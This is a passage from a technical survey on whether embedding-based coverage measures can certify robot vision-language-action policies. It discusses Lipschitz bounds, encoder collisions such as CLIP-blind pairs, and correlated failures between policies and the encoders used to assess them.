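*STEP* (2026) bounds $L$ for the denoising network of a diffusion policy in the standard way, by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of successive layers. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The common ReLU activation has a constant of 1. The paper applies this method to changes in the action sequence during denoising, but the same rules hold for changes in the embedding. Twenty linear layers with a norm of 1.5 each give a bound of $1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}325$, even if no real input is stretched nearly that much.

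A small head can have a useful bound. *LCLA* (2026) reports $L \le 0.77$ for a navigation robot's action head. When the researchers added random noise to the embeddings, the robot's success rate stayed at 100% at a noise level of 1.0, then fell to 88% at 2.0 and 75.5% at 3.0. The noise didn't change the scene, so the robot needed to keep taking the same actions. The experiment doesn't show what happens if a different scene produces nearly the same embedding.

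A small $L$ means little by itself, because a developer can make it ten times smaller by multiplying every embedding by ten and rescaling the head to match, which leaves the policy unchanged. $L$ also depends on where the developer divides the encoder from the head. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) examined RD-VLA, a policy that refines an internal representation several times before acting. Its last layer shrinks distances to at most 0.091 of their size, yet deliberately chosen changes to the pixels moved the action by about 49 times the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Dividing the network just before the last layer would give a small $L$, because the amplification happens earlier and appears in $d$ instead.

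For a particular pair of images, a developer doesn't need $L$ and can instead run the policy on both and measure the gap $g$ between its actions. The larger of the policy's two errors is then at least $(D - g)/2$.

Two methods from August 2026 try to limit how much a policy's actions change when the camera moves. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) studies a VLA that uses a learned velocity to turn random noise into movements in $N$ small steps. The proof assumes that both camera views start from the same noise, and it bounds the difference between the final actions by how much the velocities differ along the way. Each step can also enlarge an existing gap by a factor of up to $1 + L/N$, where $L$ is now the Lipschitz constant of the velocity. With ten steps and $L = 5$, a gap from the first step could grow by a factor of $1.5^9 \approx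 38$. The paper presents its bound as a qualitative motivation and warns that the constant can be loose.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) draws a box around the embedding of the original view, large enough to contain the embedding of the shifted view. It then calculates a limit on how far the actions could move for any point in the box, instead of relying on a single constant. Conformal prediction turns these limits into a statistical statement about sampled camera positions. The limits are in the units of the action, so an assessor can interpret them. But calibrating directly on the measured changes in action gives a tighter result than using the box.

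Both methods provide useful evidence when the camera has moved, since the mug is still in the same place and the robot should make the same movement. A turned handle requires a different movement, so proof that the robot will make the same one shows that it will fail.

### Which collisions an encoder hides

The error bound applies to embeddings from the policy itself. An assessor may measure distance with another encoder, but the usefulness of that distance depends on how the encoder is related to the policy.

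| Encoder used for measuring | Exact collisions it must share with the policy | Collisions it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy's own, up to some layer | All that exist at that layer | Those that arise in later layers |
| A separate encoder that is also the policy's frozen front end | All of its own | Those that the policy's later layers add |
| An unrelated encoder, or an earlier version of one retrained with the policy | None by necessity | Any that it doesn't happen to share |

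If the policy's own encoder maps two different inputs to the same embedding, the distance between them is zero, so changing the radius or collecting more reference images can't reveal the collision. Measuring distance at an earlier layer as well may reveal it.

The navigation robot that received only SigLIP's joint embedding has a frozen front end, so it can't distinguish any inputs that SigLIP maps to exactly the same embedding. But if SigLIP separates two shades of red and the small network behind it learns to discard the difference, SigLIP distances could expose that loss, because it happens after SigLIP.

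Two different photographs probably rarely get exactly the same embedding, and a policy can in principle still respond differently to two whose embeddings are nearly the same. For the two mugs, the action head would have to turn an embedding difference of 0.01 into a movement of 8 cm, which requires an $L$ of at least 8 m per unit. Training might produce such a sensitive head if the demonstrations show both handle directions. If they show only one, training does not push the policy to learn the distinction, and the developer cannot tell from the coverage figure that the other direction should be added.

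The assessor also has to measure the same output that the policy receives. If the policy takes a separate vector for each small patch of the image, a coverage tool that averages those vectors can give the same result for two images that the policy still distinguishes.

After a developer retrains the front end, the original and retrained encoders may each merge inputs that the other separates. The same is true of DINO and a policy built on SigLIP. Only experiments can show how often both merge the same inputs.

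A second camera can separate inputs that one image encoder merges. Suppose the embeddings of two scenes are 0.01 apart for an overhead camera and 0.30 apart for a wrist camera. If the policy concatenates the two embeddings, the distance between the scenes is $\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.30^2} \approx 0.30$, so the policy has information that the overhead view lacks. Joint readings can do the same. Seen from directly above, a gripper 5 cm over a box looks much like one 10 cm over it, but the joint angles differ. Two scenes that a frozen encoder maps to the same embedding are therefore certain to be indistinguishable to the policy only if all its other inputs match too. The extra inputs make a correct action possible, but a policy can still learn to ignore the wrist camera.

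### What the core-set theorem assumes

Some coverage claims cite a theorem about choosing training data. In *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sener and Savarese (2017) studied which images to label from a large unlabelled pool. They looked for a core-set, a small subset such that a classifier trained on it does well on the whole pool. A subset is a $\delta$-cover if every image in the pool lies within distance $\delta$ of an image in the subset. This is the same as 100% coverage with $k = 1$ and $r = \delta$.

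For a pool of $n$ images and $C$ classes, the theorem says that with probability at least $1 - \gamma$,

$$\text{average loss on the pool} \le \delta\,(\lambda_\ell + \lambda_\eta B C) + \sqrt{\frac{B^2 \log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, $\lambda_\ell$ limits how fast the loss changes between nearby images with the same label, and $\lambda_\eta$ limits how fast the probabilities of the correct labels change. The proof uses the fact that every image in the pool is within $\delta$ of a chosen image, on which the classifier has no loss. Its loss for the same label on the pool image is therefore at most $\delta\lambda_\ell$. The right label may also differ between the two images, which adds at most $\delta\lambda_\eta BC$. The last term allows for chance in the labels and shrinks as the pool grows.

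The theorem's bound has the same form as the robot bound $e_0 + (L + M)d$, with $\lambda_\eta$ in place of $M$. Both bounds assume that close inputs have similar correct answers. Anyone who cites the theorem to support an embedding coverage score is therefore assuming that the encoder has no harmful collisions, which is the point in dispute.

A robotics developer would have to make several other assumptions. The theorem requires zero loss on the chosen examples, which Sener and Savarese concede isn't entirely realistic, and Majumdar and colleagues' robot failed in about a third of trials under normal conditions. The theorem also requires independent samples from one source, but successive frames of a demonstration are far from independent. Finally, it applies to classifiers that label separate images, whereas a robot's next camera image depends on its last movement, so small errors can accumulate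 until the robot is in a situation that no demonstration contains.

The theorem compares the chosen images with the pool they came from. Conditions outside the pool fall under a separate generalisation error, which Sener and Savarese assume is small based on other work. This assumption may be reasonable for new photographs from the same collection, but not for a dark kitchen when all the photographs show bright ones.

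The theorem also does not apply directly to a figure such as 95% coverage, because it requires the cover to include every image. If 5% of the pool lies outside the radius, the limit on the average loss rises by up to $0.05B$, and the loss on any one of those images, which may be the ones a safety assessor cares about most, could be as high as $B$.

Even the distance changes between the proof and its use. Sener and Savarese show that a convolutional network's loss is Lipschitz with respect to the input image, with a constant of

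$$\frac{\sqrt{C-1}}{C}\,\alpha^{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of layers and $\alpha$ the largest sum of absolute input weights for any neuron. For ten classes, 16 layers and $\alpha = 2$, this is about 19,700. Their algorithm instead measures distance between activations in the network's last fully connected layer, so it uses the classifier's own encoder. For the theorem to hold with that distance, the correct labels would have to change slowly in the embedding space, which the proof for input images doesn't show.

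The algorithm still worked well for choosing data, beating the alternatives on three image-classification tasks, none of which involved robots. This supports using embeddings to decide what to label next, which, unlike a safety claim based on the bound, doesn't require the bound to be tight.

The theorem nevertheless appears in the documentation of commercial software. Lightly's *Embedding Analysis* describes a tool that selects images and reports the mean and maximum distance from each input image to the nearest selected one. It cites Sener and Savarese's theorem as proof that this distance limits the loss in performance "under certain circumstances", but doesn't list them. It concludes that a user can train on the smaller set with similar results. Lightly usually measures the distance in a 32-dimensional embedding, so the theorem applies only if those 32 numbers preserve the differences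 that change the correct answer.

### Training an encoder to preserve distances

Developers could try to train an encoder that doesn't produce collisions. Researchers who study uncertainty in neural networks have worked on this problem, which they call feature collapse. Valentin wanted to rule out this hazard for aircraft.

High accuracy doesn't show that a network's embeddings preserve the differences between its inputs. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained two small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but in a two-dimensional projection of their embeddings, the groups overlapped for one network and were much better separated for the other. A robot policy with an excellent test score may likewise have discarded differences that it didn't need to do well on the tests.

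The usual remedy is the kind of distance requirement that Valentin proposed, known as a bi-Lipschitz constraint:

$$L_1\, d_X(x_1, x_2) \le \|\varphi(x_1) - \varphi(x_2)\| \le L_2\, d_X(x_1, x_2)$$

where $d_X$ is a distance between the inputs themselves. The upper limit stops the embedding from jumping when the input barely changes. The lower limit is the one that rules out collisions, since inputs that differ by $d_X$ must have embeddings at least $L_1 d_X$ apart.

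*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin et al., 2020) builds this constraint into a method called SNGP. It works with residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. During training, SNGP rescales the weights to limit how much each correction can stretch distances (spectral normalisation). If a correction has a Lipschitz constant $c$ below 1, the block changes any distance by a factor between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$. SNGP also replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples.

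The guarantee weakens with depth. Ten blocks with $c = 0.5$ can shrink a distance to $0.5^{10}$, or about a thousandth, of its original size. The embeddings still differ, but they could easily fall within a coverage radius of each other.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) kept spectral normalisation but dropped the special output layer. Its method, DDU, fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of each class after training and treats a new image as unfamiliar if its embedding lies where the density is low. Trained on CIFAR-10, DDU distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with a ROC-AUC of 97.9, compared with 94.4 for an ordinary classifier's own uncertainty.

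House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether uncertainty scores could tell a network's correct predictions from its mistakes, which is closer to what a safety assessor needs. In simulated driving scenes with changing daylight and rain, DDU scored 46.7 on the same scale, slightly worse than guessing, while the ordinary classifier's uncertainty scored 85.4 and SNGP 85.3. SNGP's uncertainty is computed from the network's predictions, while DDU's depends only on the embedding's position. The networks labelled pixels and did not control a robot, but the result is a reason not to assume that a network's predictions are correct when its inputs are familiar.

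Postels and colleagues also found that a stronger bi-Lipschitz constraint didn't reliably improve results. They suspect this is because spectral normalisation preserves Euclidean distance between pixel values, which means little for images.

In an invented example, a small sideways movement of the camera changes the image by a pixel distance of 100, and turning a mug's handle changes it by 5. With $L_1 = 0.5$ and $L_2 = 2$, the camera movement must shift the embedding by at least 50, while the turned handle can shift it by at most 10. The constraint therefore forces the embedding to move further for the harmless change than for the turned handle. It does prevent the two handle directions from having exactly the same embedding, but any radius large enough to tolerate the camera movement will also count the turned handle as covered.

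For this reason, SNGP requires a "semantically meaningful" distance between inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), the longer paper on the method, gives the example of two sentences, whose distance should reflect their meaning and not the number of edited words. For a robot, the distance between two images should reflect how much the correct movement changes. A developer who could calculate that distance for any two images could use it to measure coverage directly.

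### Density depends on the representation

Even an encoder with no collisions can give a misleading coverage figure. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, studied detectors that flag an input as an anomaly if it lies where the training data are sparse. They assumed unlimited data and perfect knowledge of the density $p_X$, and asked what happens under an invertible change of representation $f$, which loses no information. The new density is

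$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$, and stretching lowers the density of the data. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some invertible $f$ will give every point any density one chooses. In two or more dimensions, another will swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. A density score can therefore rank the same inputs in any order, depending on how they are represented.

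Embedding coverage counts neighbours within a fixed radius, which is a rough measure of density, so it has the same weakness. For example, an encoder that outputs one number might place 100 training images evenly between 0 and 1, with 90 bright kitchens below 0.9 and 10 dark ones above. If coverage requires at least $k = 2$ training images within a radius of $r = 0.02$, any reference image in this range is covered. Stretching the part above 0.9 by a factor of ten puts the dark training images 0.1 apart. Nearly all the dark reference images then become uncovered, even though the data are the same and the stretching can be undone.

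The choice between the two figures depends on the robot. The stretched version is more useful if small differences between dark kitchens affect the robot, and otherwise the original is. Le Lan and Dinh prove that such distortions exist, but they don't show that CLIP or DINO contains harmful ones. Their result still means that a developer has to justify the choice of encoder with knowledge of the task, because more data and better density estimates can't show which encoder is right.

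An invertible change of representation leaves some quantities the same. One is the ratio of two densities, because the stretching affects both equally. If dark kitchens make up 10% of the training data but half of the expected use, and the rest are bright, the ratio of training data to expected use is 0.2 for dark kitchens and 1.8 for bright ones, however the axis is stretched. To calculate this ratio, the developer needs reference inputs that represent the operating conditions. The share of the training data in each part of a deliberately chosen partition, such as a grid of physical conditions, also stays the same, so dark kitchens are 10% of the images in either representation.

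However, if the encoder gives left-handled and right-handled mugs the same embedding, that collision cannot be inverted. A density ratio then has the same value for both, and no partition of the embedding space can separate them, although a count of handle directions from the demonstration records still can.

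## Whether encoders and policies miss the same visual differences

A separate encoder can expose a policy's collisions only where it detects visual differences that the policy misses, so it is less useful when the two miss many of the same differences.

### The encoders inside current policies

The overlap could be large because many policies contain the same encoders that developers use to measure coverage. OpenVLA contains DINOv2 and SigLIP, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *VLM4VLA*. π0 starts from PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model whose image encoder is SigLIP. NVIDIA's 2025 technical report on GR00T N1 names SigLIP 2 as the image encoder. Google describes Gemini Robotics as built on Gemini 2.0, but its 2025 report doesn't name an image encoder.

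Xing and colleagues' diversity score uses DINOv2 and SigLIP, so anyone who applied it to OpenVLA's training data would be measuring with the same two networks from which OpenVLA's developers built the policy's image encoder. Li, Deng and colleagues also used DINOv2 to compare datasets. These examples are too few to show how common the overlap is.

Encoders that share a name may still miss different visual differences, because developers often retrain the encoder along with the rest of the policy. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this retraining matters. They added a small action head to several vision-language models to turn them into policies, trained each on the Bridge V2 robot dataset, and ran 24 simulated trials on each of four tasks. The table shows average success rates.

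| Starting model | Image encoder retrained | Image encoder frozen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| PaliGemma | 55.3% | 13.3% |

Freezing the word embeddings instead of the image encoder changed the results by at most 3 points. The 7B model with a frozen image encoder had twice as many trainable parameters as the fully trained 3B model but did far worse. So the loss doesn't come from having fewer parameters to train.

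One possible explanation is that the encoders had seen few simulated images. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 4B to predict robot actions from real photographs, then built a policy from it with the image encoder frozen. The policy succeeded in 27.6% of trials without the initial training, 28.0% when the encoder was also frozen during that training, and 45.7% when the encoder could change during it. They conclude that features suited to answering questions about images lack some of the fine detail that control requires.

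This is a problem for measuring coverage with an off-the-shelf encoder, which would lack the same detail. It also means that the original SigLIP and the version inside a trained policy are now different encoders. Some developers keep them identical for part of the training. The recipe in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) freezes the image encoder and the lower half of the language model during general robot training, then retrains everything for the final task. An assessor therefore needs to know both which encoder the policy started from and which training stage it has reached.

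### Pairs of images that CLIP confuses

The best-known evidence that models built on an encoder miss the same visual differences as the encoder comes from image question-answering, not robotics. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large photograph collections for pairs of images that CLIP embeds almost identically although they plainly differ. They selected pairs automatically, keeping those with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. As coverage distances, these thresholds are less than 0.05 in CLIP and more than 0.4 in DINOv2. With a radius of 0.10 and $k = 1$, the two images in such a pair therefore cover each other under CLIP but not under DINOv2.

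The test built from these "CLIP-blind pairs" has 150 pairs and 300 questions, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The models were scored more strictly, getting credit for a pair only if they answered both of its questions correctly, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. Under that rule, people would score between 91.4% and 95.7%. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people.

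These models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. A model can do worse than guessing when two images have nearly the same embedding, because it will tend to give the same answer for both. One answer is then right and the other wrong, so the model gets half the questions right but none of the pairs. Such collisions would produce a score below the 25% expected from guessing.

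Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine visual patterns: orientation, the presence of a specific feature, state or condition, quantity, position, colour and appearance, physical structure, text, and viewpoint. They then tested ten CLIP-type encoders on 15 pairs per pattern, asking each encoder to match two images with two captions. Larger encoders and more training data helped with colour and state, but not with the other seven patterns. A grasping robot depends heavily on orientation and position, where SigLIP matched only 4 and 3 of the 15 pairs, compared with 10 for colour. The largest encoder, EVA02 with five billion parameters, matched only 2 of the orientation pairs.

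Question-answering models that contain CLIP also did badly on the patterns where CLIP did badly. Across the nine patterns, the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP each had a correlation above 0.7 with CLIP's scores. With so few patterns, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Some patterns may also be hard for any model, which could produce a correlation even if CLIP were not the cause.

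Tong and colleagues got better evidence of cause from a further experiment, in which they replaced part of LLaVA's CLIP features with DINOv2 features. As the share of DINOv2 features rose to 75%, the model answered more of the questions about visual details correctly, although it became worse at following instructions. So at least some of its errors on those questions came from the CLIP features.

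### What a disagreement between two encoders cannot reveal

The search finds a pair of images only if CLIP and DINOv2 give it sufficiently different similarity scores. Suppose two photographs show the same mug, one with the handle on the left and the other with it on the right, and both encoders give the pair a similarity of 0.97. The search discards the pair, just as it discards two nearly identical photographs. It also discards the pair if DINOv2's score is 0.80 instead, even though DINOv2 then captures a difference that CLIP largely misses.

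Left-right differences are a particular concern because the training code that Meta published for DINO and DINOv2 also flips some of the altered views horizontally. This puts some pressure on the network to represent a scene and its mirror image similarly. Some pairs in the test differ in which way an animal faces, so DINOv2 still detects some of these differences. But a search that relies on DINOv2 will tend to find only the differences it can still detect.

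The 150 pairs also don't show how common collisions are, because Tong and colleagues searched large collections for the worst cases, then wrote their questions by hand. A developer can conclude that CLIP has blind spots in orientation, but can't calculate from the pairs what share of a kitchen dataset those blind spots affect.

### Later encoders and the information that distance leaves out

A later paper, *un2CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), tries to repair CLIP using an image generator that produces a picture from a CLIP embedding. If the embedding doesn't record which way a dog faces, the generator has to guess. The method freezes the generator and retrains the encoder so that the generator can reproduce the original picture more accurately, which pushes the encoder to keep more detail. Freezing the generator also keeps the new embeddings compatible with CLIP's text encoder.

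For the standard version of CLIP, the number of correctly matched pairs rose from 26 to 44 out of 135, but two thirds still failed. On the 15 orientation pairs, the number fell from 2 to 0 for standard CLIP and rose from 0 to 1 for a version that takes larger images. A developer who switched to the repaired encoder to measure coverage of mug handles would therefore have no reason to expect better results. When Li, Zhao and colleagues put the repaired encoder into LLaVA-1.5, that model's score on the 150 question pairs rose from 24.7% to 31.3%.

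An encoder can also represent a difference that barely affects the distances between its embeddings. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested whether CLIP separates real objects from look-alikes such as toys, statues and drawings, using a collection of about 1,200 images in 16 categories. The usual method, comparing each image with two captions ("a photo of a real cat" and "an image of an object that looks like a cat"), was right at most 81% of the time.

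They then looked for a single direction in the embedding space that runs from real to look-alike. For each category $i$, they subtracted the average embedding of the real images from that of the look-alikes to get $d_i$. To test category $k$, they averaged over the other $K - 1$ categories:

$$\hat{d}^{(-k)} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \ne k} d_i$$

An image's position along this direction was enough to classify it correctly 88% of the time. When the test was on cats, the direction had been calculated without any cats. Combining the direction with a caption raised the accuracy to about 95%. These numbers are somewhat optimistic because they are the best results from several thresholds and step sizes. Still, CLIP clearly encodes the difference, even though an ordinary search by cosine similarity often returned drawings when Cohen and colleagues asked for real animals.

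Cosine distance adds up differences in every direction, so two embeddings can be close even if they differ consistently along one of them. Suppose the embeddings of a real apple and a wax apple have length 1 and differ only by 0.2 along one direction. Their cosine distance is $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$, well inside a radius of 0.10. A coverage tool would count one as an example of the other, although a classifier that uses only that direction could separate them. A developer who knows that a difference matters can use such a classifier to look for its direction, but this requires labelled examples of the difference.

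### Details that reach the encoder but not the answer

If CLIP's embeddings often contain the missing detail, some failures of models built on CLIP must arise in later layers. Researchers check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output to detect one difference. If the probe detects the difference but the full model doesn't, the encoder's output contained the information and the later layers didn't use it. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains probes on the outputs of the image encoder, the layer that connects it to the language model, and the language model itself, which helps to show where the information is lost.

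*Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested vision-language models on very simple drawings, with questions such as whether two circles overlap. The models often answered incorrectly. Probes on the features of CLIP and SigLIP showed that both encoders had kept the necessary information and that it was still available to the language model.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found the same thing in six vision-language models, whose encoders included CLIP, SigLIP and Qwen's own. It examined altered images that tended to leave the model's answer unchanged. For each model, it trained a probe on the encoder to tell altered images from originals. The gap is the probe's accuracy minus the rate at which the model's answers changed, and it was between 0.66 and 0.71. A probe that guessed would be right half the time, which could produce a gap of up to 0.5. The measured gaps imply that every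 probe was right at least 66% of the time. But detecting that an image was altered is easier than extracting the detail that a question asks about.

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tested more directly whether a language model uses the signals its image encoder supplies. It trained the language model on diagrams while keeping the encoder frozen. Accuracy improved on every aspect of the diagrams, so the language model must have learned to use signals that the encoder already supplied. For aspects in the paper's "Multiple" category, retraining the encoder as well gave better results, which suggests that the original encoder represented those aspects only weakly.

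Wrong answers on CLIP-blind pairs don't always come from a failure of CLIP. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, split the features of LLaVA-Next's image encoder into recognisable concepts and traced which ones influenced the answer. In one picture from the 150 pairs, a gloved hand holds a cup, and the model answered that the cup was on a surface. The encoder had detected gloves, and the model answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten". In another picture, an elderly person stands with a walker, and the model answered "sitting". The encoder had responded to wheelchairs and sitting, and the model answered correctly when Lim and colleagues removed those concepts. They report three case studies, too few to show which kind of error is more common.

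Losing a visual difference in the policy's later layers is less of a problem for coverage than losing it earlier, because an early layer or a separate encoder may still represent it. These studies support measuring coverage in early layers or a separate encoder as well as in the policy's late layers. They don't show that the distances would be large enough to cross a coverage radius, because a probe can detect a difference that contributes almost nothing to cosine distance.

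### What robot training does to visual features

Robot training could give the policy different blind spots from the encoder it started with. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built from. They used simulated scenes with several boards, each showing a symbol. OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board named in the instruction, while Prismatic only had to say whether the board was present and where. The table shows five of the eight kinds of symbol.

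| Symbol | Prismatic | OpenVLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 69% | 69% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% |
| Arrow direction | 47% | 26% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% |
| Public information sign | 62% | 24% |

Placing a carrot is harder than naming a board, which could explain part of the drop. But the movement was the same for every symbol, and OpenVLA matched Prismatic on colour, so clumsy movements can't be the main reason. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that the policy kept colour because it is useful in robot data, and lost what the demonstrations never required. The loss of arrow direction is worrying because it is a matter of orientation. However, the policy could fail on arrows because it doesn't link the word "left" to the picture correctly, even if it still represents the visual difference.

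Kachaev and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on intermediate visual features to recognise 100 kinds of object in ordinary photographs. Accuracy was 79.9% for the released OpenVLA and 77.5% after further training on 1,400 demonstrations. They call this a substantial reduction, but 2.4 points is small next to the losses in the table. The released OpenVLA had already been through large-scale robot training, so the comparison can't show how much that earlier training reduced accuracy.

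The damage seems to lie mostly beyond the image encoder. Kachaev and colleagues added a training objective that keeps the policy's features close to those of C-RADIOv3, a frozen general image encoder. Average success with unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 53% to 61% when they applied the objective to the middle layers of the policy's language model, but was 55% when they applied it to the policy's image encoder instead. This evidence is indirect, because the best place to apply a repair may not be where the damage occurred.

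Other work supports this with different methods. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) shows in t-SNE plots that training a vision-language model directly on robot actions degrades its image encoder's features. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) compared a policy's text representations with the originals, using a similarity scale where 1 means the same geometry. Standard training on demonstrations lowered the similarity to 0.34.

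Freezing the encoder avoids this drift but usually makes the policy perform much worse. In Kachaev and colleagues' experiments, OpenVLA with a frozen image encoder succeeded in at most 5% of trials under every condition. *VEGA* (2026) compared five versions of a related policy on two simulated tasks, and the one with the original DINOv2 frozen did worst on both. The result depends on the encoder, though. With FiT3D, an encoder with richer spatial features, the frozen version succeeded at ringing a bell in 35% of trials under easy conditions, compared with 20% for a policy with the usual encoder and much more robot data.

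So retraining the encoder adds information that control needs and removes some that the demonstrations don't require. To choose between the retrained encoder and a frozen copy of the original, a developer would need to know how often the frozen copy detects differences that the retrained one has lost, and how often it misses differences that the policy has learned to detect. None of these studies measures both on the same pairs of scenes.

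### When different encoders help with different disturbances

*Ego Guidance* (2026) offers some evidence that a developer's choice of encoder matters because encoders have different weaknesses. Its policy learns to predict both the robot's next movements and the features of a future camera image. The paper compares six ways of encoding that future image and tests each resulting policy on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with seven kinds of disturbance.

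Average success was 76.2% with SigLIP 2 as the target, 75.6% with Qwen's image encoder and 74.9% with DINOv2. Wan-VAE, a target designed for reconstructing images, gave only 60.0%. The differences among the top three averages may be due to chance, even over three training runs. But the policies had different strengths. DINOv2 gave the best results under sensor noise and changed object layouts, while Qwen's encoder was best under changed lighting and background textures.

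The encoders in this experiment only supplied training targets, and the policy processed camera images with its own vision-language model. The result shows that the choice of encoder affected what the policy learned, but not which visual differences each encoder misses. The paper's real-robot trials didn't compare encoders.

Kachaev and colleagues found less variation when they swapped C-RADIOv3 for other encoders. C-RADIOv3 came first, followed by DINOv2, Theia and SigLIP, and this order was the same for unfamiliar objects and instructions, visual disturbances, and changes in position. That looks more like a difference in overall quality than complementary strengths, although the three broad categories could hide differences between individual disturbances. Using SigLIP as the target brought almost no improvement over training without one, perhaps because OpenVLA already contains SigLIP.

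The largest comparison on real hardware concerns touch. In *TACTIC*, Bien, Oliveira Makowski and colleagues (2026) ran 2,180 trials with robot fingers whose soft surface is filmed from inside. They combined five encoders for these touch images with five ways of feeding the result into the policy. No encoder was best on all four tasks. Two combinations using the encoder Sparsh had the best averages, yet both did extremely badly at wiping a board. The trials support the general point that the task determines which features matter, but they provide no evidence about CLIP or DINO because the scene cameras used the same kind of encoder throughout.

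These training methods may also give a policy an encoder's blind spots, even if the encoder isn't part of the finished policy. If a policy was trained to predict SigLIP 2 features or to stay close to C-RADIOv3, the developer should measure coverage with a different encoder.

### The argument that networks converge

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola's *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) predicts that such differences will shrink. As Kachaev and colleagues describe it, networks represent the world more similarly as they gain parameters, data and tasks, even if some learn from pictures and others from text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality.

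If the hypothesis is right, its consequences for coverage depend on what the networks converge to. A shared model of reality that included handle direction would make both CLIP and the policy more reliable. But networks could also become alike because their training leaves out the same things. Measured similarity would rise in both cases, but the blind spots would disappear only in the first.

The evidence for convergence is also weaker than the name suggests. Huh and colleagues compare which inputs are neighbours in two embedding spaces. The maximum score is 1, and their best scores between language and vision models were around 0.16. They leave open whether this means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. They also point out that robotics has no standard way of representing the state of the world comparable to those for images and text. An average over many neighbours is also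 weak evidence about any one physical difference, since two encoders could represent kitchens, animals and cars similarly and still represent handles differently.

The hypothesis inspired Kachaev and colleagues' method, and the method worked. But their results make it harder to apply the hypothesis to policies. If robot training led towards the same representation as general image training, the policy wouldn't need an extra objective to keep it close to that representation.

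However, separately trained encoders of the CLIP type do show similar weaknesses. Tong and colleagues published scores on the nine patterns for the best-known variants, including SigLIP, DFN, MetaCLIP and EVA02. For the versions of these four with the largest networks and the smaller image size, the scores of any two encoders correlate at between 0.83 and 0.96 across the patterns. Without colour and state, the two easy patterns, the correlations are still 0.70 to 0.89. These figures are rough because each pattern has only 15 pairs. They also show only that the same patterns are hard, since two encoders that each solve 3 of 15 position pairs might solve different ones.

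In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) used far more images and found a weakness shared by all 25 CLIP variants they tested. They tested the variants on photographs taken by blind people and people with low vision, which are often blurred, badly lit or oddly framed, as a robot's camera images can be. On average, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than on ordinary web photographs. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best variant to 22.8 for the worst.

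Part of the explanation is that the variants share data. Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of three huge image collections and found that objects such as guide canes appeared 16 to 17 times less often than everyday objects. A larger collection of similar captions had the same imbalance. The weakness also carried over to three systems built on CLIP, for finding objects, outlining them and generating pictures. By the same reasoning, if captions seldom include which way a handle points, many separately trained encoders of this kind could all miss it.

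### Why separate development doesn't give independent failures

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. For critical systems, they hoped to have several teams write the same program separately and then choose the output by vote. If the teams' mistakes were independent, two programs would rarely fail on the same input.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem, without working together. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to only about 130 such inputs. Some parts of the problem were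 harder than others, and students working separately made mistakes on the same parts.

The same calculation applies to a policy and an encoder. For a physical change $x$, such as a turned handle, let $\theta_p(x)$ be the chance that a policy built in a certain way merges the two scenes, and $\theta_e(x)$ the chance that a separately trained encoder does. Averaged over all the changes that matter,

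$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_p]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_e] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_p, \theta_e)$$

The first term is the value under independence. The covariance is positive if changes that are hard for policies also tend to be hard for encoders.

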